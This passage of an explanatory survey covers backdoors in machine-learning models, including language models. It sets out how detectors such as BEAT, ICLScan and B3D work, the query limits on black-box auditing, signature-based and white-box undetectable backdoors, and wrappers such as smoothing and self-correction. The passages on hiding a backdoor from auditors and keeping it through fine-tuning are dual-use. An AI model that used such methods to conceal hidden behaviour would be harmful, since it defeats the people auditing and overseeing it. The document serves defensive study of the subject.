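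| CleanGen | Probability of each token | Those whose output a reference model finds unlikely | No extra, plus a reference model |

A customer of a model that returns only text could run ICLScan before signing a contract. If the model reliably refuses harmful requests, the customer could also run BEAT after signing. Both would probably miss a backdoor that adds a slogan the customer hadn't thought of.

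### Flawed code

A backdoor that inserts security flaws into code is especially hard to catch. BEAT looks for missing refusals, but a model has no reason to refuse a request for ordinary code. ConfGuard and DualSentinel look for memorised text, but the same flaw can appear in different places and with different variable names. Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* that scans based on consistent tokens, such as BAIT, don't work on source code, for this or a similar reason. Their scan needs only queries and looks for vulnerabilities in the code instead of repeated wording.

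Code has the advantage that other software can inspect it. The customer can run a vulnerability scanner on every program the model writes, whether or not the request contained a trigger. This is worth doing anyway, because clean models also write insecure code. Flaws that the scanner can't detect will still get through.

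## Are there backdoors that no feasible number of queries can find?

A customer with no idea what the trigger looks like can still send the model ordinary test inputs and wait for a wrong answer. How long this takes depends on how often the trigger turns up by chance. If a fraction ε of test inputs contain it, the probability that m random inputs all miss it is

(1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−mε)

To bring this probability down to η, the customer needs about

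m = ln(1/η) / ε

queries. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the figures for a trigger in one input per thousand. It takes 1,000 queries on average to meet the trigger, 2,996 for a 95% chance of meeting it and 4,606 for a 99% chance. For a trigger in one input per million, a 95% chance takes about 3 million queries, or $3,000 at a tenth of a cent each. That is about as many as DeBackdoor uses to search a ten-class model.

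The customer must also know the right answer to each input to notice a wrong one, and few banks have 3 million past applications with reliable labels. The bigger problem is that the attacker chooses ε. A yellow Post-it might appear in a test photograph by accident, but if the trigger is a random 128-bit password, the probability that a random input contains it is about 1 in 3.4 × 10^38. A 95% chance of finding it would require about 10^39 queries, or about 3 × 10^22 years at a billion queries a second.

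### Rare in tests, common in use

If a model answers all 3,000 test inputs correctly, the customer can be 95% confident that triggers make up less than about one in a thousand inputs of the kind tested. But the inputs the model receives in use may be different. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that its makers tested on very few snowy roads and then sold to someone who lives where it always snows. With a backdoor, the attacker creates the difference deliberately by sending the trigger.

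Srivastava therefore uses two frequencies: ε for triggers in tests and δ for triggers in use. The average harm per input, on a scale from 0 to 1, is ℓ₀ without a trigger and ℓ₁ with one, and L is the gap between them. The risk in use is

R = δ · ℓ₁ + (1 − δ) · ℓ₀

An auditor who draws m test inputs at random has to estimate R from the model's answers. Srivastava considers two possible models, one safe and one with a trigger, that behave identically on every input without the trigger. Whatever method the auditor uses, the average error on at least one of the two models is no less than

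(δL/4) · (1 − ε)^m

Suppose triggers occur in one test input per million but in 1% of inputs in use, every trigger causes full harm, and nothing else causes harm. The risk is then 0 for the safe model and 1% for the backdoored one. After 100,000 queries, the lower bound on the error is 0.23 percentage points. An auditor who ran no tests and guessed 0.5% would be wrong by 0.5 points either way, so the queries can remove at most 55% of that error. The bound becomes small only once the number of queries, m, is several times 1/ε, and by then the auditor is likely to have encountered a trigger.

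### When one answer gives no hint about the next

The trigger searches described earlier do much better than random testing because each answer helps them choose the next query. Srivastava's second theorem covers auditors who choose queries this way, but in a setting where the answers don't help them choose.

In the theorem, a random function gives every possible input a number between 0 and 1, and the inputs with numbers below ε are the triggers. The function comes from a family in which knowing the numbers of up to m − 1 inputs reveals nothing about the number of another. A random straight line shows how this is possible for two inputs. Even if someone knows the line's height at one point, its height at any other point could still be anything, because its slope is unknown. For m inputs, Srivastava uses a curve with m random coefficients.

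Two nearly identical images can therefore have different numbers, and a query that narrowly misses a trigger looks the same to the auditor as any other miss. However the auditor chooses queries, each new one has a probability ε of hitting a trigger, so m queries find one with a probability of at most mε. If one in a million images is a trigger, 100,000 queries find one with a probability of at most 10%.

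The matching bound on the error in estimating risk is

(εL/4) · (1 − mε)

This is much weaker than the bound for random testing. With the same numbers it comes to about two in ten million, which is too small to worry an auditor. Triggers scattered at random are as rare in use as in tests, so there is hardly any risk to misjudge. The limit of mε on the chance of finding a trigger is more useful.

Triggers become common in use only if somebody knows where they are. Srivastava handles this case with a third, cryptographic theorem, in which every input in use carries a trigger and an efficient auditor still can't distinguish the dangerous model from a safe one. The theorem requires that the auditor can't compute a certain function hidden inside the model, because an auditor with access to that function could produce triggers at will. An older result by Goldwasser and colleagues doesn't have this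 weakness.

### A trigger that only the key holder can make

Goldwasser and colleagues compare a model h from honest training with a model h̃ from the attacker's version of the same training. A testing program A may send either model any queries it likes, and finally answers 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". The backdoor is black-box undetectable if, for every efficient program A, the difference

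| Pr[A answers 1 when querying h] − Pr[A answers 1 when querying h̃] |

is negligible. Both "efficient" and "negligible" have exact meanings here, which depend on a security parameter n, such as the length of a key. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A difference is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other such fraction. The attacker can therefore defeat a faster computer by using a somewhat longer key.

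Their backdoor relies on digital signatures, which phones and computers use to check that a software update comes from its maker. The maker has two keys. It uses the secret signing key to turn a message, such as the update, into a signature, and anyone can use the public verification key to check that the signature belongs to that message. Someone who has only the verification key can't produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing valid signatures for many messages of their choice.

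The backdoored model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature:

h̃(x) = the attacker's chosen answer, if the signature in x is valid

h̃(x) = h(x), otherwise

Suppose a program could tell h̃ from h with a million queries, and the difference defined above was 10%. The two models give identical answers until the program sends an input with a valid signature, so it must send one in at least 10% of its runs. Anyone could then run the program on the clean model, check each query with the public verification key, and get a forged signature about once in ten runs. A good test for the backdoor would therefore provide a way to forge signatures, so no such test is feasible if forgery is infeasible.

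This argument holds whether the API returns hard labels or exact probabilities, because the two models give identical outputs on everything the tester can send. It also holds however the tester chooses the queries, because the theorem covers the programs that produce MNTD's tuned inputs and Model X-ray's maps, as well as any method invented later.

The attacker needs room in the input for the signature. If the secret in the loan example were only the last two digits of the requested amount, a tester could try all 100 endings. A common type of signature is 512 bits long, equivalent to about 154 decimal digits, which fits easily in an ordinary photograph but not in an application with five short fields. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built the attack for image classifiers by hiding a signed message in the picture. They trained the network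 as usual and put the signature check beside the network, so its accuracy didn't change. A vendor who runs the API could do the same, and the customer would see only the answers.

### What the proof assumes

The proof holds only if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example, because it is fast, while recovering the primes from the product seems to take far too long. Any one-way function is enough to build a secure signature scheme.

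Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which means, roughly, that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. Most computer scientists expect this to be true. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that people have considered this a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. The result fits the expectation that P ≠ NP, but even a proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't show that one-way functions exist, because a problem can be hard in its worst cases and still be easy in typical ones, and cryptography needs typical cases to be hard.

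Basu and Sabin (2026), in the Axios article *AI's assault on the impossible*, report rumours that AI models have already solved mathematical problems whose solutions would be dangerous to publish, and warn that an answer to P versus NP could put bank transactions and nuclear secrets at risk. An answer would create that risk only if it showed that P = NP and came with a practical algorithm. Such an algorithm might also let auditors find signature backdoors.

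A weakness in one signature scheme would hurt the attacker less than a general method of breaking such schemes, because the theorem works with any secure scheme. Ngo and colleagues point out that attackers can use schemes designed to resist quantum computers.

### Catching a trigger without being able to copy it

The signature backdoor is also what Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicable. Someone who sees many triggered inputs, even triggered versions of inputs they chose themselves, gets no help in making a new one. This again follows from the security of signatures, because making a new trigger would mean forging a signature.

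To show why the backdoor needs a signature, Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simpler one that uses a fixed secret checksum. A random input passes an n-bit checksum with probability 2^(−n), so random testing will almost certainly miss the backdoor when n is large. But someone who collected enough triggered inputs could work out the rule and apply it to other inputs.

Non-replicability protects Snoogle's business, since a client who has bought one doctored application can't use it to doctor a friend's. It also limits what the bank can learn from catching an attack. The bank can show that two almost identical applications got opposite answers, which is good evidence that something is wrong with the model, but it can't use the caught application to produce more triggers or predict what the next one will look like. If the trigger were a sticker, a single stickered photograph would be enough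 to reproduce the attack.

### Would the parameters settle the matter?

The basic signature backdoor does not hide its signature check from someone who reads the model, so an expert might notice a component that a loan classifier doesn't need. But even with the complete code, the expert could not find an input that triggers the backdoor, because the code contains the verification key, which cannot be used to create signatures.

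A stronger property, white-box undetectability, means that no efficient program can distinguish the two models even with a full description of each, including all the parameters. Goldwasser and colleagues achieved this in 2022 for two simple kinds of model. One uses random Fourier features, a method that sets the first layer randomly and trains only the last layer. The other is a network with one random hidden layer. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers. For random Fourier features, detecting the tampering is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers use these problems as the basis for encryption meant to resist quantum computers.

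These backdoors are weaker in other ways. The trigger in the random Fourier features construction is the same change to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract to find the trigger and use it on any other input. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that a person without the key can efficiently find even stronger adversarial examples for that model than the key provides, so a perfectly hidden key may still give the attacker no special power.

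*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* reports a working version of the backdoor made with ordinary numerical software. A series of statistical tests failed to distinguish the backdoored models from clean ones, but the paper did not reproduce the proof that detection is hard.

Later papers extend the white-box results to more realistic models:

- Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, cover any network whose owner scrambles it before release with a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation. They extend the idea to language models under a further assumption, and describe their constructions as purely theoretical.
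- Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, alter finished image classifiers, including modern ones. Neural Cleanse and two other detectors, all with full access, had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
- Bogdanov and colleagues cover deep networks with a random first layer and certain limits on the later ones. Even unlimited computing power would barely help a tester, but their key makes two very different inputs give nearly the same output, which is not the same as forcing an answer of the attacker's choice.

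The table compares the main results. The last column shows whether a person who sees an input before and after the trigger is applied can apply it to other inputs.

| Result | Models covered | Hidden from | Others can copy the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Queries | No |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Simple networks with a random first layer | Full access | Yes |
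| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated networks | Full access | No |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Finished image classifiers | Full access | Yes |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Some deep networks with a random first layer | Full access and unlimited computing | Yes |

An owner may have a practical reason to obfuscate, or scramble, a model, such as protecting trade secrets or private training data. In the setting that Kalavasis and colleagues study, a dishonest owner can use the same obfuscation to hide a backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this attack far from practical because the obfuscation is extremely inefficient.

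The attack by Choudhary and colleagues is the closest to real use, but its guarantee is limited. They prove that a tester can't distinguish the backdoored model from a clean model with random noise added to its parameters, and that under certain conditions the noise leaves every prediction unchanged. But in their experiments, the backdoored models were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals. If the noise alone doesn't reduce accuracy, a customer who knew the clean model's accuracy could detect the larger of these losses with a thousand test images. The proof holds as the network's layers become very wide, and real layers may not be wide enough.

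Access to parameters still helps in less extreme cases. Srivastava analyses an auditor with a probe, a tool that reads the model's internal values and flags inputs that activate the hidden behaviour. If the probe is right 90% of the time both with and without a trigger, the auditor can estimate the risk to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, using about 62,000 inputs from actual use and the same number of test inputs. This number doesn't depend on how rare triggers are in tests. But the auditor needs a working probe and a sample of inputs from use, and may have neither before deployment.

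### Surviving further training

Further training by a customer who has the model's parameters may not remove a hidden backdoor. Experiments on traffic signs and on language models have shown this, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that further training can fail completely.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, measures how a small change to each parameter would affect the model's errors, and adjusts the parameters accordingly. The customer's training data contain no valid signatures, so a signature backdoor's check always returns "invalid" on them. In most natural versions of the check, small changes to its parameters don't alter that result. Gradient descent therefore leaves the check as it was, while the rest of the network learns normally.

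Goldwasser and colleagues also prove, more generally, that any neural network can be converted into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same outputs and that gradient descent cannot change. The new network is redundant enough that changing any single parameter doesn't affect the output, so every gradient is zero. But a customer who trained the model on new data would find that it had learned nothing, and would presumably become suspicious. The ordinary signature backdoor doesn't have this weakness.

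The 2022 paper left open whether a backdoor can be undetectable with full access and also survive further training. Choudhary and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened their backdoor in only some settings, so a customer could not rely on fine-tuning to remove it.

### Why poisoned models are easier to catch

These theorems are consistent with the experiments, in which methods such as B3D and AEVA correctly identified more than nine in ten backdoored models on standard image sets. The signature theorem shows that no efficient query test works on every model, since an attacker can build a backdoored model that passes all such tests. The experiments measure how often a test works on models that researchers backdoored in particular ways, mostly by poisoning the training data.

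Poisoning plants a backdoor imprecisely. The network learns whatever feature best separates the stickered examples from the rest. That feature is seldom the exact sticker, so the network also responds to the accidental triggers that the searches found. A signature check adds no accidental triggers, and a nearly valid signature affects the output no more than a random one, so a search cannot find a valid signature by gradual improvement.

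Goldwasser and colleagues themselves write that poisoning strategies "likely fail to be undetectable", because earlier researchers had found statistical traces of them inside the network. Choudhary and colleagues also note that poisoning can leave separable traces in a network's internal representations. Srivastava points out that practical defences look for some regularity, such as triggered inputs that cluster together inside the network or respond unusually to small changes, and that the models in the theorems have none. Srivastava adds that the bounds don't imply that typical trained models hide behaviour this way.

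A backdoor can be harder to find in practice than one triggered by a crude sticker without being provably undetectable, as one based on a digital signature can be. No theorem guarantees that the poisoned networks in the Trojan Detection Challenge are undetectable, but the extra training their makers gave them made several well-known detectors unreliable.

A vendor who writes the software can simply add a signature check, but a stranger who posts poisoned pictures online controls only training examples and would have to use them to teach the network to verify signatures. None of these papers shows how to do that, and it seems unlikely to work, because valid and nearly valid signatures look alike to a network that learns from patterns. Query tests are therefore most useful when the owner is an honest victim of poisoned data, and least useful when the owner is the attacker.

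In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 models have a backdoor. B3D flagged 98% of backdoored models and 4% of clean ones in its tests. If all 100 backdoors came from the kind of poisoning used in those tests, 2 of the backdoored models would pass along with 9,504 clean ones, and the chance that a passing model had a backdoor would fall from 1% to about 0.02%. If 10 of the 100 used signatures instead, B3D would flag those 10 only as often as clean models, and the chance would be about 0.12%. If all 100 used signatures, 96 would pass, and the chance would still be 1%, however many queries the auditor made.

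## Can a backdoor be removed without being found?

A customer who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to get safe answers from it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, because soap removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. They credit the analogy to Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors. The equivalent of soap for a model is a wrapper, a program that takes the customer's input, sends the model other inputs, and calculates an answer from the replies. Practical input cleaning works in a similar way, but without a proof.

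### Averaging over nearby inputs

The simplest wrapper is smoothing, which averages the model's outputs over many noisy copies of the input x:

h̃(x) = average of h(x + t) over random noise t

Here h is the supplied model, h̃ is the smoothed one, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each feature. For models whose outputs lie between −1 (refuse) and 1 (approve), Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that

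|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2 / σ) · ‖x − y‖

average error of h̃ ≤ average error of h + 2Lσ√d

where ‖x − y‖ is the straight-line distance between two inputs, d is the number of features and e is about 2.718. L limits how fast the true answers change: moving an input by a distance of 1 changes its true answer by at most L.

The limit on how much nearby outputs can differ holds for any model, even a malicious one. The limit on the error also assumes that the true answers change gradually as the input changes and that inputs are spread evenly over some region. A customer who doubts these assumptions can measure the smoothed model's accuracy on clean data.

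More noise protects against larger triggers but allows larger errors, so the customer needs to know how large the trigger can be. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, L is 0.001 and σ is 0.5. Smoothing then adds at most 0.1 to the average error, and a change of length 0.03 moves the output by at most 0.23. But turning one pixel from black to white is a change of length 1, which raises the limit on the output's movement to 7.7. Outputs can't differ by more than 2, so the theorem guarantees no protection against a one-pixel trigger. Limiting that trigger's effect to 0.25 would require a σ of about 15, which would raise the limit on added error to about 3, too large to be useful.

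These are worst-case limits, and smoothing can do better in practice. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Lecture 17*, their notes from an MIT course, give a sharper result for classifiers, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. The wrapper returns the label that the model gives most often to the noisy copies. If that label has probability p, no change shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the wrapper's answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve to its left. With σ at 0.5, R is 0.64 when p is 0.9 and 1.16 when p is 0.99, which is enough to cover one pixel. When p is barely above one half, R is close to 0.

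The customer has to estimate these averages by querying the model. The number of queries needed depends on the precision but not on the number of features. By the formula in the 2022 paper, estimating h̃ to within 0.1 with 99% confidence takes about 1,060 queries for each input, and estimating it to within 0.01 takes about 106,000.

A more basic objection is that smoothing relies on the model's answers near x. An attacker who wants a wrong answer for a particular input can make the model wrong on all nearby inputs too, so every noisy copy gets the same wrong answer. In the 2024 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a tax authority that buys a fraud detector from a company called Eve, which has built in a secret list of people whose returns always pass. Adding noise to the figures on one of these people's returns doesn't change the result, and the list is too short to affect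 the detector's measured accuracy.

The signature backdoor can survive smoothing too. According to the 2022 paper, an attacker can encode the signature with an error-correcting code, which keeps it readable after noise is added as long as the trigger is much larger than the noise.

### Asking about random inputs instead

Self-correction avoids inputs near x altogether. Computer scientists developed it in the 1980s for programs that give the right answer on most but not all inputs. It requires random self-reducibility, which means anyone can compute the answer for a chosen input from the answers for randomly chosen ones.

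The easiest case is a linear function over a finite field. Suppose every feature and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 100, and arithmetic wraps round after 100 as the hours on a clock do after 12. The true answer is a weighted sum of the features,

f(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

so f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r) for any two inputs. To find f(x), the customer draws a random input r, asks the model about x + r and about r, and subtracts:

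f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

For example, let f(x) = 3x₁ + 7x₂, with all arithmetic modulo 101. The right answer for x = (20, 13) is 151, which reduces to 50, but an attacker has made the model answer 0 there. The customer draws r = (90, 45), so x + r reduces to (9, 58). The model correctly answers 80 for r and 29 for x + r. Subtracting the first answer from the second gives −51, which reduces to 50. The customer gets the right answer without knowing the weights or learning that the model would have answered x incorrectly.

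Now suppose the model is wrong on 1% of all inputs, and the attacker has chosen which ones. Because r is uniformly random, x + r is uniformly random as well, whatever x is. Each query therefore has a 1% chance of hitting a wrong answer, and an attempt fails at most 2% of the time. The customer makes 15 attempts with fresh random inputs and takes the most common result. This can go wrong only if at least eight attempts fail, and the chance of that is at most

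Σ C(15, k) · 0.02^k · 0.98^(15−k) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, summed over k from 8 to 15

or less than 2 in 10 billion. The 30 queries would cost three cents at a tenth of a cent each.

The customer queries x itself only in the very unlikely case that r is zero or equal to x. A trigger in x, whether a sticker or a digital signature, has no effect because adding r scrambles it. Corrupting the inputs near x doesn't help the attacker either, since x + r is no more likely to fall there than anywhere else. The attacker would have to corrupt a large share of all inputs. Even if the model is wrong on 10% of inputs, 15 attempts together give the wrong answer only about 0.4% of the time, and an ordinary accuracy test would easily reveal that many errors.

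The argument assumes that the model is a fixed function, so its answer to one query doesn't depend on the others. This is true of a sealed copy that keeps no record between queries. But a dishonest vendor that runs the API could compare the queries in a batch, notice that many pairs differ by the same x, and falsify the replies. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2024) describes a related way for a weak device to use two powerful ones without revealing its input x. The weak device sends r to one and x + r to the other, which keeps x secret only if the two powerful devices don't communicate.

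The method extends to polynomials, in which features can be squared or multiplied together. Alam and Saalmann explain how to do this by drawing a random line through x:

ℓ(t) = x + b · t

where b is a random input. Each of the points ℓ(1), ℓ(2) and so on is uniformly random by itself. Along the line, a polynomial of degree d in many features becomes a polynomial of degree d in the single number t, and d + 1 values determine it. For degree 2, the customer needs three queries, and the answer is

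f(x) = 3f(ℓ(1)) − 3f(ℓ(2)) + f(ℓ(3))

If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, each attempt fails at most 3% of the time.

### Real numbers don't wrap round

Incomes and pixel values don't start again from zero when they pass a maximum, so if a feature must lie between 0 and 1, adding 0.5 to 0.9 gives an input outside the range. Even when x + r stays within the range, its distribution depends on x, so an attacker who chooses x can influence which inputs are queried.

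Goldwasser and colleagues solve this by drawing two random points on a straight line through x. Each point, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the whole range. They extend the line through the model's two answers to estimate the answer at x, repeat this several times, and take the median of the estimates.

Suppose the inputs fill a 20-dimensional ball of radius 1 centred on x. Each point should be drawn in a random direction from x, at a distance r with probability density proportional to r¹⁹, which places nearly all the points close to the surface. If the distance were drawn uniformly instead, half of the points would lie within 0.5 of the centre. That inner ball contains only 0.5²⁰ of the volume, about a millionth, so an attacker could corrupt all of it with almost no loss of accuracy and spoil half the queries.

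The correct rule magnifies small errors because it estimates a value at the centre from two points near the surface. If the points are 0.90 and 0.95 from the centre, and the model's answers are off by 0.01 in opposite directions, the estimate can be off by 0.37.

### What the proofs promise

Goldwasser and colleagues call a wrapper a secure mitigation if its answers are essentially those of a clean model that doesn't depend on the supplied one. For numerical answers, this means that for each set of true labels there is a clean function g such that, for every input x* and every sufficiently accurate supplied model,

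Pr[ |wrapper's answer for x* − g(x*)| > δ ] is negligible

where δ is the error the customer can tolerate. The wrapper must also be accurate on average and cheaper than training a new model, since otherwise the customer could throw the supplied model away.

The definition allows some wrong answers, because the clean function g can make mistakes, as an honestly trained model does. The attacker can't choose where those mistakes occur, but may still be able to raise or lower an answer within the tolerance δ.

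The customer can test the supplied model on labelled examples to check that it is accurate enough. The proofs assume nothing else about the model, but they assume that the true labels follow, or nearly follow, one of the patterns in the table. Here n is the number of features.

| True labels close to | What the wrapper produces | Queries | Required accuracy of the supplied model |
|---|---|---|---|
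| A linear function | One answer at a time | Independent of n | Within δ/(20n) on nearly all inputs |
| A polynomial of degree d | One answer at a time | Proportional to d, independent of n | Within δ/(nd²)^d on nearly all inputs, ignoring constants |
| A Fourier-heavy function | A whole new model | Grows as a power of n | Wrong on at most (τ/12)² of inputs |

Local mitigation produces one answer at a time, while global mitigation produces a whole clean model. Local mitigation takes less work for each input, but the customer must keep running the wrapper for as long as the model is in use. The local wrappers in the table need no labelled data beyond the accuracy check, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples.

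The supplied model must be very accurate. Suppose it sets credit limits from 100 features, and the bank can tolerate an error of $1,000. For a linear function, the model must be accurate to within 50 cents on nearly all inputs. If the true labels contain only random noise that no attacker controls, a more elaborate wrapper magnifies errors by about n^0.9 instead of n, where n is the number of features, or 63 times instead of 100. It also prevents the attacker from shifting the average answer for a chosen input, although the attacker can still make the answers more erratic. The wrapper needs some correctly labelled data.

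For polynomials, some magnification on this scale is unavoidable if the wrapper has to recover the true value. Goldwasser and colleagues compare the function that is always 0 with

(1 − x₁² − … − xₙ²)^(d/2)

on a ball of radius 1. With 100 features and degree 4, the two differ by less than 0.01 on more than 99% of the ball, but by 1 at the centre. If the supplied model always answers 0, it is accurate for both functions, and no number of queries can show which one gives the true value at the centre.

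Fourier-heavy functions take yes-or-no features as inputs, coded as 1 and −1. Any function of such features can be written as a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the features, such as x₁ · x₃. The function is Fourier-heavy if every nonzero weight in this sum has an absolute value of at least τ.

The wrapper uses queries to list the heavy parities in the supplied model. It then discards the model's weights and estimates new ones from correctly labelled data. An attacker who keeps the model accurate enough can shift each weight by at most τ/3, which is too little to change which parities are listed. The new model therefore depends only on the true labels and the labelled data.

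A decision tree that asks at most three yes-or-no questions before each decision is Fourier-heavy with τ = 1/4, so global mitigation allows the supplied model to be wrong on at most one input in 2,304. For trees that ask ten questions, the limit is about one in 38 million. Global mitigation still takes far fewer steps than training for some functions of this kind. The number of steps it needs grows as a fixed power of the number of features, while the standard learning method needs on the order of 1,000¹⁰ steps for 1,000 features and trees about ten questions deep.

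### Why some assumption about the labels is unavoidable

Suppose a separate coin toss decided each input's true label. The labels of other inputs would then give no information about the label of an input x. A wrapper could only guess x's label or repeat the model's answer for x, which the attacker may have chosen.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that when labels are set by coin tosses, any global mitigation that uses k labelled examples and q queries is no more accurate than a learner that sees roughly k + q random labelled examples and never queries the model. In this setting, mitigation therefore has no advantage over training from scratch.

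Assuming that the labels have a simple pattern isn't always enough either. A 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman shows that queries give a method essentially no advantage over random examples if the method has to work for every possible distribution of inputs. A learner can collect a large labelled sample and treat it as the full set of possible inputs. It can then answer any query about those inputs by looking up the label in the sample instead of querying the model.

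This applies to mitigation because the supplied model may give the true label for every input, in which case querying it is the same as querying the true labels. The proof fails when the method only has to work for inputs spread evenly over a known range, because a sample is very far from covering the range evenly. The positive results above rely on this exception.

### A game with a random trigger

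Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask instead when a defender can recognise a trigger as it arrives. They define a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original classifier f from a known class, such as linear classifiers.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored classifier f* from the same class. It must disagree with f at x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
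4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to tell which.

The trigger has to be random because, if the attacker could choose it, the original and backdoored classifiers could swap roles, and no defender could do better than guess. In Goldwasser and colleagues' 2024 paper, the attacker does choose the input, as a loan applicant would, but doesn't control the true labels or the distribution. The paper's wrappers also only have to give a clean model's answer, whereas Christiano and colleagues' defender has to work out whether the original classifier would have answered differently.

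With unlimited computing power, the defender can win nearly every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with 100 features, it is 101.

The defence trains many replacement classifiers, each on a small random sample of inputs labelled by the suspect model. The defender raises an alarm if most of the replacements disagree with the model on an incoming input. If the backdoor affects one input in 50,000, each replacement can be trained on about 10,000 inputs with at most a 20% chance that any of their labels is corrupted. For the linear classifiers, the defender then fails about 3% of the time. If the backdoor affects one input in 1,000, the samples have to shrink to about 200 inputs to stay within the same 20% limit, and the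 proof no longer guarantees that the defender does better than guessing.

Although rare triggers are harder to find by random testing, they are easier to catch in this game because the defender already has the suspicious input, and a rare trigger can't contaminate the data that trains the replacement models. The defence uses only the model's answers, even though the game gives the defender full access. A customer with query access and a supply of typical inputs could therefore run it without knowing any true labels.

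The training may take too long to be practical for some classes. Christiano and colleagues prove that any efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. They also prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all reasonably small circuits, which covers practically any fast program.

Full access can also make a defence much faster. For decision trees with evenly distributed inputs, the defender can count the tests an input goes through before the tree reaches a decision. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million goes through 30 or more tests, so a very long path is suspicious. A customer who sees only the tree's decisions can't count the tests.

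### Do images and text have the right structure?

No one has shown that the labels used in vision or language tasks are randomly self-reducible. For a photograph of a stop sign, the wrapper would need a set of other pictures, each of which looks like a random photograph by itself, whose labels together imply "stop sign". Adding a random photograph and subtracting its label doesn't work, because labels like "speed limit" and "cat" can't be subtracted from each other. Blurred or cropped copies carry information about the sign, but they stay close to the original, where the attacker may have corrupted every answer.

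Loan applications come closer to meeting the theory's assumptions, since a linear function might predict credit limits fairly well. But the local wrappers also assume that inputs are evenly distributed over a known region. Real applications cluster, and most random combinations of age, income and requested amount match no real applicant. Most of the wrapper's queries would be such combinations, and a bank that tests a model on past applications learns little about its accuracy on them.

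Later work has found the needed structure in more places, though not in these. Erata and colleagues, who include Goldwasser, built a program that searches for such relations automatically. It found them for 64 of 80 functions used in science and machine learning, including the first known one for the sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that logistic regression uses to turn a score into a probability:

s(x) = s(x + r) · (s(r) − 1) / (2 · s(x + r) · s(r) − s(x + r) − s(r))

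These functions all have known formulas, however, and nobody has a formula for whether a picture contains a stop sign.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026), which studies what transformers can compute without written reasoning, uses self-correction for a task similar to combining a long series of card shuffles. The method inserts a random shuffle after each step and undoes it before the next, so every step looks random. The inserted shuffles cancel out except at the two ends, where they are easy to remove.

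*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) gives a different reason for a defence to do some of its computation after an input arrives. Under cryptographic assumptions, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss construct a text-like task with many valid answers, on which a defence that computes after seeing the input beats every defence that publishes a fixed model. Their result concerns adversarial inputs rather than backdoors, and they designed the task for the proof.

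Alam and Saalmann list as open questions whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way, how well these wrappers would work in practice, and whether combining them with smoothing would help. Some requests to a language model do have the right structure, such as addition, though a calculator would handle that more efficiently. A customer who wants x + y can ask for (x + r) + (y − r) several times, with a different random r each time, and take the most common answer.

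## How do limits on access shape a customer's or auditor's options?

Self-correction needs only a model's answers, while Neural Cleanse needs its gradients. The owner decides what the interface returns, and therefore which defences the customer can use. In the table, supervised access means auditors run tests on the model's internals while the parameters stay on the owner's servers.

| Access | Defences it adds | What the owner risks |
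|---|---|---|
| Text or hard labels | AEVA, Model X-ray, SCALE-UP, TeCo and BBCaL for classifiers; ICLScan, self-feeding and BEAT for language models; smoothing and self-correction | Distillation; slow recovery of simple classifiers |
| Class probabilities | B3D, DeBackdoor, MNTD, BProm, STRIP | Fast recovery of simple classifiers |
| Log-probabilities of tokens | ConfGuard and DualSentinel; BAIT and CleanGen if the customer can also write part of the answer | Recovery of hidden prompts; with logit bias, recovery of the last layer |
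| Direct input to the last layer | HTell | Recovery of that layer, in 513 queries for ResNet18 |
| Supervised internal access | Neural Cleanse, activation clustering, statistics of the parameters, trial fine-tuning | Leaks through auditors; reconstruction of parameters from the values they see |
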